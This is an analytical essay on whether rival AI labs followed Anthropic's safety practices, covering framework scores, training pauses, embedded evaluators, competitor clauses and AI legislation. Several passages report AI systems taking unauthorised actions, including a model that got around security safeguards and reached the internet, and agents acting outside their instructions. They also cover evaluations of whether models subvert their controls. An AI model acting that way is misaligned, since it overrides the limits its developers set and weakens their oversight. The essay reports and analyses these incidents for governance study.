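The marks are low partly because the researchers deliberately chose a demanding standard, which they describe as aspirational. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework, so G42's third place deserves some caution.

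The study also measured how much companies could gain by copying one another. The researchers combined the best score any company had achieved on each criterion into a "peer ceiling" of 54 percent, which a company could reach just by adopting the strongest provisions its peers had already published. The median company scored 18 percent, and even Anthropic, the leader, was 20 points below the ceiling.

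That is hard to reconcile with a strong race to the top, because the better provisions were all public and competitors could easily have read them. The gap was widest in governance, where the ceiling was 75 percent and the median was 20. However, most of the frameworks were less than a year old when the study came out, so companies had had little time to adopt each other's provisions. The study also graded Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company has since rewritten.

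More recent grades don't show rivals catching up either. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, asks outside experts to grade companies. In its *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+ for their safety frameworks. In July 2026, Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Meta rose from D+ to C-, while xAI fell from D+ to D.

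These changes are small, and the grading is loose enough to produce some of them by chance. The seven-member panel had one new member, not every expert graded every subject, and each could decide how much weight to give the evidence. Meta's rise does support the case for continued improvement. But the three leaders' scores moved further apart between December and July, when a race to the top should have narrowed the gap.

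### From documents to conduct

Stelling and colleagues graded what companies promised in their frameworks but didn't check whether they kept those promises. Their method would therefore score a careless company with a well-written framework higher than a careful company that publishes little.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, shows how far the two can diverge. It promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. A draft of the framework had also contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks, and the final version, released the following month, no longer had them.

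Yet xAI reported that it had substantially implemented its safety framework, according to a company survey in the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025). Anthropic gave the same answer, and OpenAI said its implementation was still in progress. The survey puts xAI ahead of OpenAI, so it mostly measures how companies like to describe themselves.

Companies' earlier pledges to governments had a similar problem. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) checked the promises made in July 2023. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, companies had kept them unevenly, doing best on measures such as watermarking AI-generated content and worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the twelve safety frameworks cover weight security, so companies wrote about it more consistently than they could show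 they were doing it. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of a company's defences would also help thieves.

The July 2026 index looked for some of the tests a serious framework would call for. No company, including Anthropic, had run a human uplift trial on the flagship models the panel examined. This is a controlled experiment that tests whether access to a model makes people better at causing harm. Almost no company had obtained a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. Anthropic had therefore not yet given its rivals much to copy in this area.

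Anthropic claims some influence over what other companies do. It writes that some have put in place classifiers against biological weapons "in a similar vein" to its own, but it doesn't name them or explain why it thinks they were following its lead.

Governments have kept asking for more. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a White House accord that the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. They agreed to controls that monitor their models for dangerous abilities, internal teams that make sure the controls work, and further audits. Seven of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded had scored zero on internal audit, so the White House obtained a promise that three years of competition had mostly failed to produce. The accord is voluntary, and signing it does not ensure that the companies will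 carry it out.

### Big Tech companies and independent labs

The first two companies to publish a framework were independent labs. The third was Google DeepMind, which Google had owned for a decade. Being part of a large company did not stop it from adopting the idea long before most independent developers did.

Large companies were somewhat more likely than independent developers to keep their Seoul promise. Of the eight established technology companies that signed, six published a framework: Amazon, Google (counted together with Google DeepMind), Meta, Microsoft, Naver and Nvidia. Only five of the ten independent developers did: Anthropic, Cohere, Magic, OpenAI and xAI. The other two signatories were G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, both from the United Arab Emirates, and only G42 published a framework.

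With so few companies, the difference could easily be due to chance. Large companies also have lawyers and policy staff who can readily produce such a document, and several of the independent developers that failed to publish one were Chinese and answered to a different government.

The six large companies all had quality scores between 10 and 21 percent, while independent labs took the top two places and two of the bottom three. Independence seems to allow a developer to do unusually well or unusually badly, and the founders' priorities may decide which. This fits the idea that Anthropic needed control of its own decisions to write the first policy, but doesn't establish it. There was only one first policy, and nobody knows whether the same people could have persuaded Google to publish it.

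Google DeepMind's weakest score was for governance, at 12 percent, and the 2026 index found it unclear which internal body could halt a release without executive leadership's agreement. A lab inside a parent company may find it harder to promise who will make the final decision. But Meta, which has no parent company, scored only slightly better.

Inflection comes closest to showing what happens when a larger company absorbs a lab. It signed the White House commitments in 2023 and replied to the British request as an independent frontier developer. Microsoft hired most of its staff two months before the Seoul summit, leaving a much smaller business. Inflection still signed the Seoul commitments, and its co-founder Reid Hoffman said he looked forward to discussing "our safety framework" at the summit in France. In December 2025, METR still listed Inflection among the companies that had not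 published a framework. Microsoft published its own in early 2025.

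## Do competitors follow later steps, including steps back?

Writing a safety framework is fairly easy for a company. Anthropic took several harder steps in 2025 and 2026. It blocked some of its customers' requests, held back models and let outsiders inspect its work. Rivals that matched these steps would change how they behave as well as what they publish. Anthropic also loosened its own policy in February 2026, and rivals could have copied that too.

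### Filters against biological weapons

Anthropic has used its ASL-3 classifiers to guard against biological weapons since May 2025. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints Amodei's reply to a critic, which lists the company's biological safeguards among steps that were "very costly to us commercially". Amodei justified the safeguards by citing worrying results from trials of how much the models help would-be attackers, and some possible attempts at misuse that Anthropic had blocked. Eight months before that reply, Anthropic had called the cost of ASL-3 reasonable. Both descriptions could be right, since a company can afford a filter that still loses it some biologists as customers, but neither includes a figure.

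OpenAI put an automated monitor for biological and chemical threats on its o3 and o4-mini models in April 2025, a month before Anthropic activated ASL-3. This timing weakens Anthropic's claim that other companies followed its lead. Anthropic had published research on this kind of classifier a few months before OpenAI deployed its monitor, so OpenAI may have learned from it. But both companies' models were approaching dangerous levels of biological knowledge at about the same time, and both companies had frameworks that called for safeguards at that point, so OpenAI would probably have needed a monitor in 2025 anyway.

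### Holding models back

From February to June 2026, Anthropic limited who could use its Mythos-class models instead of putting them on general sale. Amodei includes this delay in his list of costly steps. By September, OpenAI and Anthropic were both releasing some models first to select partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

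Anthropic's example may have made a limited release easier for OpenAI to defend, but OpenAI had already released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, when Amodei worked there. Companies also have to consider how officials will react to a powerful model, and might limit a release partly to keep the government from restricting it first. Anthropic, for example, has had to respond to a US export control directive to suspend all access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

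OpenAI disclosed a pause in training before Anthropic did. When Anthropic disclosed its own around the start of September, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) described it as the second leading lab to do so and compared it with OpenAI. Anthropic had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that came to light in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing new features.

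Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI also delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet. Each company was dealing with misbehaviour by its own models, which is enough to explain the pauses without either company copying the other.

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. No incident had prompted the delay, which was mainly meant to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes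 Amodei as calling the delay very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that the company might have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a fake delay would probably provoke a whistleblower. I think the second commenter has a point, but a whistleblower could more easily expose a lie about the delay than a real delay that happened to suit the company's schedule.

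Later the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay proposing shared safety standards and evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. They didn't announce a new delay in it to match Anthropic's, and OpenAI's September delay can't have been a response to an announcement in November. If a rival now puts off training when nothing has gone wrong, that will be much better evidence of influence. A similar test is whether rivals adopt Anthropic's other new measure, which is to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve future models.

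OpenAI's public position changed during 2026. In June, Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or pause AI development. A day earlier, OpenAI had published a report arguing that democratic governments, and not companies acting alone, must determine the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). By November, OpenAI was proposing limits that developers could adopt themselves. Anthropic's campaigning may have contributed to this change, but OpenAI's experience with its own models in the intervening months was also a fairly good reason for it.

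### Embedded evaluators

The clearest case of a rival responding to Anthropic concerns embedded evaluators. In September 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay with a three-step plan for slowing AI development. The first step was for companies to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Amodei later said Anthropic committed to this "voluntarily and unilaterally".

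On September 12, Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that the company would do the same. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes his pledge as a response to Anthropic's. The practice is specific and unusual, and Altman made the pledge within days of Anthropic's, so the match is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

OpenAI still had its own reasons to allow outside review. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that new cases of AI agents acting outside their instructions had been coming to light every week or two since late August. These cases strengthened calls for independent checks. OpenAI might have offered some outside review without Anthropic's example, but Altman would have been less likely to offer employee-level access.

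On September 29, the heads of six companies signed the White House's Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The accord came 17 days after Altman's pledge, so it probably didn't cause the pledge, though officials may have been talking to the companies earlier.

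The accord's promise is also weaker. A company could keep it by hiring an auditor and sending over the documents it chose. Google accepted outside scrutiny in principle by signing, but the accord doesn't oblige it to give anyone a desk, a company laptop or permission to question staff.

Anthropic announced its own arrangement on October 15. Six people from METR would get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encouraged its employees to share information with the six as they would with colleagues working on alignment. It compared the arrangement to regulators placing resident examiners inside the largest banks. It was also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, on more limited terms.

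OpenAI followed on November 16 with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who would spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to review the tests OpenAI runs after pretraining for behaviours such as deception and manipulation. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* gives its publication terms.

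| | Anthropic's agreement with METR | OpenAI's agreements with four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment staff | Limited to a scope agreed with each group |
| Power to stop publication | None | None, but OpenAI can ask for a delay |
| Redactions | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Confidential information |
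| Freedom to discuss the limits | METR can describe redactions and say whether they were justified | Apollo Research can explain the conditions and limits of its work |

OpenAI has more groups inside its offices, and they will study different problems. But Anthropic's evaluators, unlike OpenAI's, can pursue a question beyond an agreed subject. That matters a lot if the most serious problem is in a subject nobody thought to include.

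Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI deserves credit for the pilot, since nobody was forcing the company to run it, but that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge of employee-level access. He notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention the pledge. AI safety researchers made a similar complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

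By December 4, Apollo Research was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the work, possibly so far that Apollo could not tell whether models would act against users or whether safeguards would catch them (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had taken the full scope to be "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). The pilot is less than a month old, so the two sides may yet settle the dispute. Apollo could complain in public only because it had negotiated the right to, which is a point in favour of OpenAI's agreement.

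Anthropic's openness also has limits. On November 5, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up AI research at the company. The evaluators wrote that they could share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this study, a much broader right than the one it described for the embedded team.

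Anthropic told METR that the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That reason is sensible, but it complicates the "race to the top", Amodei's idea that competition will spread Anthropic's safety practices. In this case, competition also gave Anthropic a reason to withhold evidence about risk from the public.

Deep access led an outside group to a finding that Anthropic might not have welcomed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But it publicly disagreed about the company's early warning threshold for automated research, which METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed. Rivals now have a concrete example of what they would be agreeing to if they gave outsiders similar access.

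On this evidence, Anthropic quickly got OpenAI to make a promise and, two months later, to adopt part of the practice. METR may also spread the practice between the two companies, since it now works inside both.

### What Anthropic took back

Anthropic used to describe its responsible scaling policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. This implied that the company would pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic dropped this language in version 3.0, released on February 24, 2026, and Williams and Freund of GovAI rank the change among their main concerns.

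Anthropic turned some measures it had promised to take on its own into recommendations for the whole industry. One was security strong enough to stop a state's hackers from stealing a model's weights. Another was an "affirmative case" for models that can automate AI research, a document explaining how Anthropic had reduced such a model's risks to an acceptable level. Anthropic now only recommends that developers make a strong argument of this kind. It kept its existing protections in place.

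In return, Anthropic said it would publish a risk report every three to six months, assessing the overall danger from its models, including unreleased models that it judged to pose significant extra risks. It would also publish a roadmap of safety goals, such as finding better ways to search its models for weaknesses, and grade its own progress. The company said these goals are not hard commitments.

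Anthropic's main reason was that a company pausing alone would fall behind less careful developers and lose its ability to do safety research. It also blamed ambiguous test results and a political climate hostile to regulation. Another argument was that if crossing a threshold means an expensive pause, a company has a reason to decide that its model hasn't crossed it. METR's November finding suggests that some disagreement about where a model stands remained after the pause was removed, although this could be an honest dispute over evidence that is hard to interpret.

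Williams and Freund first reacted badly to version 3.0 and then warmed to it. Anthropic could have kept its promise and either paused, which they already thought unlikely, or used an escape clause when the time came. They preferred its decision to drop the promise openly and explain why. But many companies had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund worried that others would use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return.

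They were writing within a few weeks of the change and named no company that had done this. Later events in 2026 don't look like a general retreat. OpenAI delayed training, opened its offices to evaluators and published data it had kept secret. This doesn't prove that version 3.0 did no harm, because a company that quietly decides not to strengthen a promise leaves outsiders no earlier text to compare and has no reason to credit Anthropic for the idea.

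### Competitor clauses

Some of the loosening started well before version 3.0. Several frameworks contain a competitor clause, which lets a company relax its safeguards if rivals release comparable models without them.

| Framework | When the company may do less |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | In an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | If another developer passes, or is about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards |
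| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | If other developers don't adopt similar protocols |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Stronger safeguards become recommendations, which it adopts if others do or if it has a clear lead |

The clauses come with different conditions. In its 2024 version, Anthropic said it would put significant effort into persuading the US government to act. OpenAI promised to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, check that it would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind used looser wording, treating some measures as recommendations for the whole industry because they would do little good if only one company took them.

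Anthropic broadened its competitor clause four months before Google DeepMind's 2025 framework and six months before OpenAI's. If Anthropic deserves credit for OpenAI's first safety framework because it came out three months after Anthropic's, then by the same reasoning Anthropic is partly responsible for the other companies' competitor clauses. I don't think the order of events settles either case, since all three companies faced the same problem and lawyers at any of them could have thought of such a clause.

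Version 3.0 also moved Anthropic closer to Google DeepMind's approach of a year earlier, in that both present the hardest measures as things for the industry to do together. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and allow itself to lower them if rivals did less, but now it starts with weaker ones and raises them if rivals do more.

One new provision works in the other direction. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has more effective safeguards, it will make a significant effort to match them, provided it can do so at a comparable cost. For example, if Google found a better way to stop thieves from copying model weights, Anthropic would have to try to match it, unless doing so cost Anthropic much more than it had cost Google.

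Williams and Freund welcome this promise and want other companies to make it too. If only Anthropic is bound by it, an improvement at Google would spread to Anthropic but perhaps no further. If all the leading companies made the promise, an improvement at any of them would put pressure on the rest. The promise's main weakness is that companies keep their security methods secret, so Anthropic may never learn enough about a rival's safeguards for it to apply. Evaluators who work inside more than one company might help, if their contracts allow them to say which safeguards are better.

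### A step that began at OpenAI

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published the perplexity of its models going back to GPT-3.5, a measurement that the leading labs rarely share. The figures appeared in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. The model reads a passage one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and gives a probability *p* to each token that actually comes next. Over *N* tokens, its average loss is

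*L* = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

and its perplexity is *e* raised to the power *L*. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower is better.

OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on a fixed set of material from its own codebase, and *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed the figures for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then at a rate of about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. Competitors could see from the figures how quickly OpenAI was improving. Pachocki acknowledged this drawback but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed it.

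OpenAI hoped that developers would use the measure to set common limits, with each promising not to go past a certain loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Outsiders quickly used the disclosure to press Anthropic. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thanking OpenAI and adding, "More than Anthropic did!" Mowshowitz called on Anthropic and Google to publish their own figures.

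Anthropic followed on December 4, twelve days after OpenAI. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that he was "responding in kind". This is an insider's account of why a rival acted, and it's better evidence of influence than most of what Anthropic offers for its effect on others. OpenAI set the example here, but Anthropic had some part in it too, since Pachocki linked to Amodei's September essay when explaining why the industry needed shared measures.

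Kaplan also argued that loss alone would make a poor speed limit. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on the reply, Kaplan cited OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had a lower loss than the company's o3 model but scored 137 on a measure of overall capability, against 149 for o3. A limit based on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers train a model on tasks by rewarding good results.

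A company could also change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. If a limit covered only pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that behave in unintended ways. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents, which supports this objection.

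Along with loss, Kaplan wants companies to track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. METR had been studying that speedup at Anthropic a month earlier, when the company redacted most of the best evidence.

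## Can a lab owned by Big Tech argue for AI laws as freely as an independent one?

A company can drop a voluntary safeguard whenever it wants, and other developers can ignore Anthropic's example. Laws can address both problems, so Anthropic argues for them as part of its strategy. A parent company would have more reason to control this part of the strategy than any other, since a new law would apply to the parent too.

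From 2024 to 2026 the leading AI companies had to respond to the same few bills, so we can compare their positions. Anthropic supported some measures that its investors opposed. It also asked for weaker terms more than once, and in October 2026 a leak revealed that it had drafted a federal bill that angered many of its usual supporters.

### California's SB 1047

In 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced Senate Bill 1047, which would have covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety and security protocol, similar to a safety framework, and give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The state could have sued a developer that failed to meet these requirements, even before anyone was harmed.

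| Company | Position in summer 2024 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Support if amended, then benefits "likely" greater than costs |
| OpenAI | Opposed, wanted federal rules |
| Google | Opposed unless amended |
| Meta | Had "concerns", said the bill would deter innovation |
| Microsoft | Officially neutral, preferred a national law |
| Amazon | Belonged to a trade group that opposed the bill |

Google's and Meta's entries come partly from a legislative committee's analysis described in Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. Microsoft's position comes from a company lobbyist's statement to Lovely (2024), in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*. Lovely also points out that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta were members of the trade group, TechNet. Anthropic therefore belonged to a group fighting a bill that Anthropic was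 trying to amend.

Other business groups wanted no bill at all. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators in a *Floor Alert* (2024) that "no amount of fine-tuning" could fix it. In July, Anthropic (2024) sent the committee seven pages of proposed changes and said that it did not support the bill as written but would if the legislature made all of them.

Anthropic wanted the law to require each developer to publish a protocol but let the developer decide what went into it. The state could step in before any harm only if a developer failed to write or follow its protocol, lied about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. If a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability.

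The reasoning was that nobody yet knew which practices worked. Anthropic's leaders had spent months drafting their own scaling policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product, so a new state agency might easily require the wrong things. This is a serious argument, but liability is a weak deterrent against the worst outcomes, because a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth.

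Some of Anthropic's other requests were harder to defend on safety grounds. It wanted 15 days instead of 72 hours to report a safety incident, and it wanted narrower protection for whistleblowers. Google, Meta and Microsoft had said little about whistleblowers in their own letters, according to The Markup (2024).

Anthropic also wanted to delete two sections affecting cloud providers. One would have made them check who was buying large amounts of computing power, and the other would have required uniform pricing for computing power and AI models. Anthropic argued that the first duplicated federal rules and the second had nothing to do with catastrophes. It may have been right about both, but Amazon and Google, two of the largest cloud providers, were its investors. There is no public evidence that either asked for the deletions.

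The legislature adopted many of Anthropic's amendments. On August 21, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain of this. The same day, OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener to oppose the bill, arguing that only the federal government should regulate frontier models. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

Both labs were independent and relied on large investors, yet they took different sides on the bill. OpenAI opposed it even more firmly than Microsoft, its main partner. Independence let each lab choose its own position, but it didn't push either of them towards supporting regulation.

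### Where Anthropic broke with its investors

Anthropic's disagreement with Google over SB 1047 was fairly mild, but they disagreed more sharply in 2025, when Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from passing AI laws for ten years. Amodei opposed the freeze and proposed a national transparency standard, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. In June 2025, the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging senators to pass the freeze.

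The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Given that margin and the objections from state officials of both parties, Anthropic probably didn't change the outcome. But it had publicly opposed something its two main corporate investors wanted, and both continued to provide it with money and computing power.

In September 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, Wiener's replacement for the bill Newsom had vetoed. OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant if they had signed up to European rules or a federal testing agreement. Two trade associations with Big Tech members, the Consumer Technology Association and Chamber of Progress, lobbied against the bill.

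*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying weakened SB 53 before it passed. In a reply that Mowshowitz reprints, Amodei has since said that Anthropic argued for a stronger version and was not what held the bill back. When it endorsed the bill, Anthropic asked for more detail about companies' tests and for regulators to have the power to update the rules, which gives his account some support.

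Anthropic was less enthusiastic about New York's RAISE Act, a similar bill. In June 2025 its co-founder Jack Clark complained that it was too broad and that its fines could threaten smaller companies, though Anthropic took no official position. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the final version.

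### Google DeepMind and Google

Google DeepMind is not known to have publicly disagreed with Google on any of these bills, including SB 1047. Google told lawmakers that SB 1047 would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to Local News Matters.

People at a lab inside Google can still speak about AI's dangers. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, signed a 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Improve the News' *Employees at Meta, OpenAI, Google Sign Letter* reports that some Google employees also signed a letter supporting SB 1047, along with staff at Meta and OpenAI. But the employees were speaking for themselves, and the statement Hassabis signed was too general to guide a legislator's vote.

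Legislators lacked a second developer willing to discuss how burdensome compliance would be. Anthropic could tell the California committee that it had applied its scaling policy to two major product launches and found the burden reasonable. Google DeepMind had published its own framework two months earlier and could have offered similar evidence. Its leaders may have agreed with Google that the bill was bad, so their silence doesn't prove that Google stopped them from speaking. Still, if Google bought Anthropic, legislators would probably lose the one frontier developer that has argued for bills the rest of the industry opposed.

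### How safety frameworks became law

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and, before releasing a powerful new model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. California's attorney general can seek penalties from a company that doesn't follow its own framework. The RAISE Act also requires a published framework, and it gives companies 72 hours to report an incident.

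The EU's AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks, and a code of practice published in July 2025 describes one way to comply. Developers that follow the code write a framework that sets out levels of risk and the safeguards for each. Developers can decline to sign the code, but they must still meet the duties in the act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

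According to Senator Scott Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, companies disclose their safety plans privately to a government agency under the EU's act, while California's SB 53 makes them publish less detailed ones. Wiener's office also wrote that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments", naming Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. That is good evidence that the law grew out of company safety frameworks, but not that it grew out of Anthropic's in particular.

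A comparison with Anthropic's 2024 letter gives a stronger hint.

| | SB 1047 in July 2024 | Anthropic's proposal | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety document | Required, must meet certain standards | Required, contents up to the company | Required, contents largely up to the company |
| Grounds for state action before harm | Failing to meet the standards | Not following the document, lying about it, or imminent catastrophe | Breaking the document's commitments or the law's other duties |
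| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 15 days |
| New regulator | Yes | No | No |
| Liability after a catastrophe | State can sue for penalties | Shared, if a poor document contributed | Nothing new |

SB 53 matches Anthropic's proposal on four of the five rows. The exception is liability, which Anthropic had offered in place of stricter enforcement. California accepted the lighter enforcement but did not add the liability.

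The resemblance doesn't prove that legislators were following Anthropic. After the veto, Wiener needed a bill that Newsom would sign, and almost every company in the industry wanted lighter rules. A working group that Newsom appointed had recommended a "trust, but verify" approach, and Wiener expanded SB 53 in July 2025 to reflect its advice. Anthropic publicly endorsed the bill two months later, too late for the endorsement to have shaped those amendments, although its staff could have worked on them privately.

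The working group's report cited findings that developers themselves had disclosed about sudden increases in dangerous abilities, and Wiener's office named OpenAI and Anthropic as examples. This supports Amodei's claim that publishing risks helps the public oversee the industry, though some of the credit goes to OpenAI too.

### What a change of owner would leave in place

If Google bought Anthropic, it would still have to publish a framework for Anthropic's models, report incidents and tell the truth about its tests. The same duties apply to developers that never wanted to copy Anthropic, so it no longer matters who owns the lab that first tried these practices.

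Governments can also build on each other's laws without a lab's help. Illinois legislators followed California and New York with SB 315, which added independent audits. The first draft of a federal bill then expanded on the audits, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

However, these laws mostly require companies to have a framework and be honest about it, not to keep it strong. SB 53 was already in force in February 2026, but it didn't stop Anthropic from dropping its pledge to pause that month. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode has also criticised Anthropic for writing a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework", which he says has no binding provisions on models the company uses internally. Amodei defends the separate document as necessary for flexibility, which a new owner would also have.

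Congress could also override the state laws. President Trump has urged it to do so, and in June 2026 Anthropic asked Congress not to unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law, according to the Miami Herald. That month, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft that would block state laws on AI development for three years, Mollenkamp reported. They introduced a version in July as the FRONTIER Act.

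### Anthropic's leaked bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Anthropic confirmed the draft was its own and described it as a version of proposals it had been making since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

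Suppose an outside evaluator found that a new model could help someone release a biological weapon. If the risk was imminent, the evaluator would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. To block the model, the department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage.

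The court would owe no deference to Commerce or the evaluator. It would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public, but the draft did not require it to consider the harm from leaving the model available. No other federal agency could suspend the model. The draft would also have overridden state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, including much of the California law that Anthropic takes credit for supporting.

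In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The draft let evaluators certify themselves, and the legal researcher Charlie Bullock warned that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or models, so only Congress could strengthen the rules later. Calvin thought the draft probably made it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model than under existing law. However, Hashim preferred the draft's provisions on security, models that escape control and automated AI research.

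Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied within days. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, he conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He said the damage thresholds came from California law and probably needed another look. He defended the role of the courts, saying a government could abuse the power to halt a model.

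That worry is reasonable, since the government had already ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models. But Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that some AI accidents can't be undone. He wants the government to be able to take a model down first and defend the decision in court afterwards. I find this more convincing for the gravest risks, provided the hearing comes quickly, because a developer can recover from a few days of wrongful suspension far more easily than the public can recover from a biological attack.

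Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote the draft to protect itself after the executive branch targeted it. The 2024 letters suggest that Anthropic's preference is older, though the events of 2026 may have strengthened it. In those letters, Anthropic asked California to allow action before harm only in a few cases, such as an imminent catastrophe or a company lying about its protocol, and worried about the attorney general's power to seek court orders.

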